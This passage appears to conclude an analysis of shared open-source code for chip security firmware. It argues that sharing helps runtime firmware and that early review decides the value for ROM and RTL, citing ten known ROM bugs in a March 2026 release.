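On current evidence, sharing code is clearly better for the runtime firmware, because one fix can reach every vendor's chips and customers can verify that it was applied. For the ROM and RTL, the benefit depends on how much the design is reviewed before the first chipmaker builds it into a chip. The March 2026 release had ten known ROM bugs, which suggests that this review was finishing too late.
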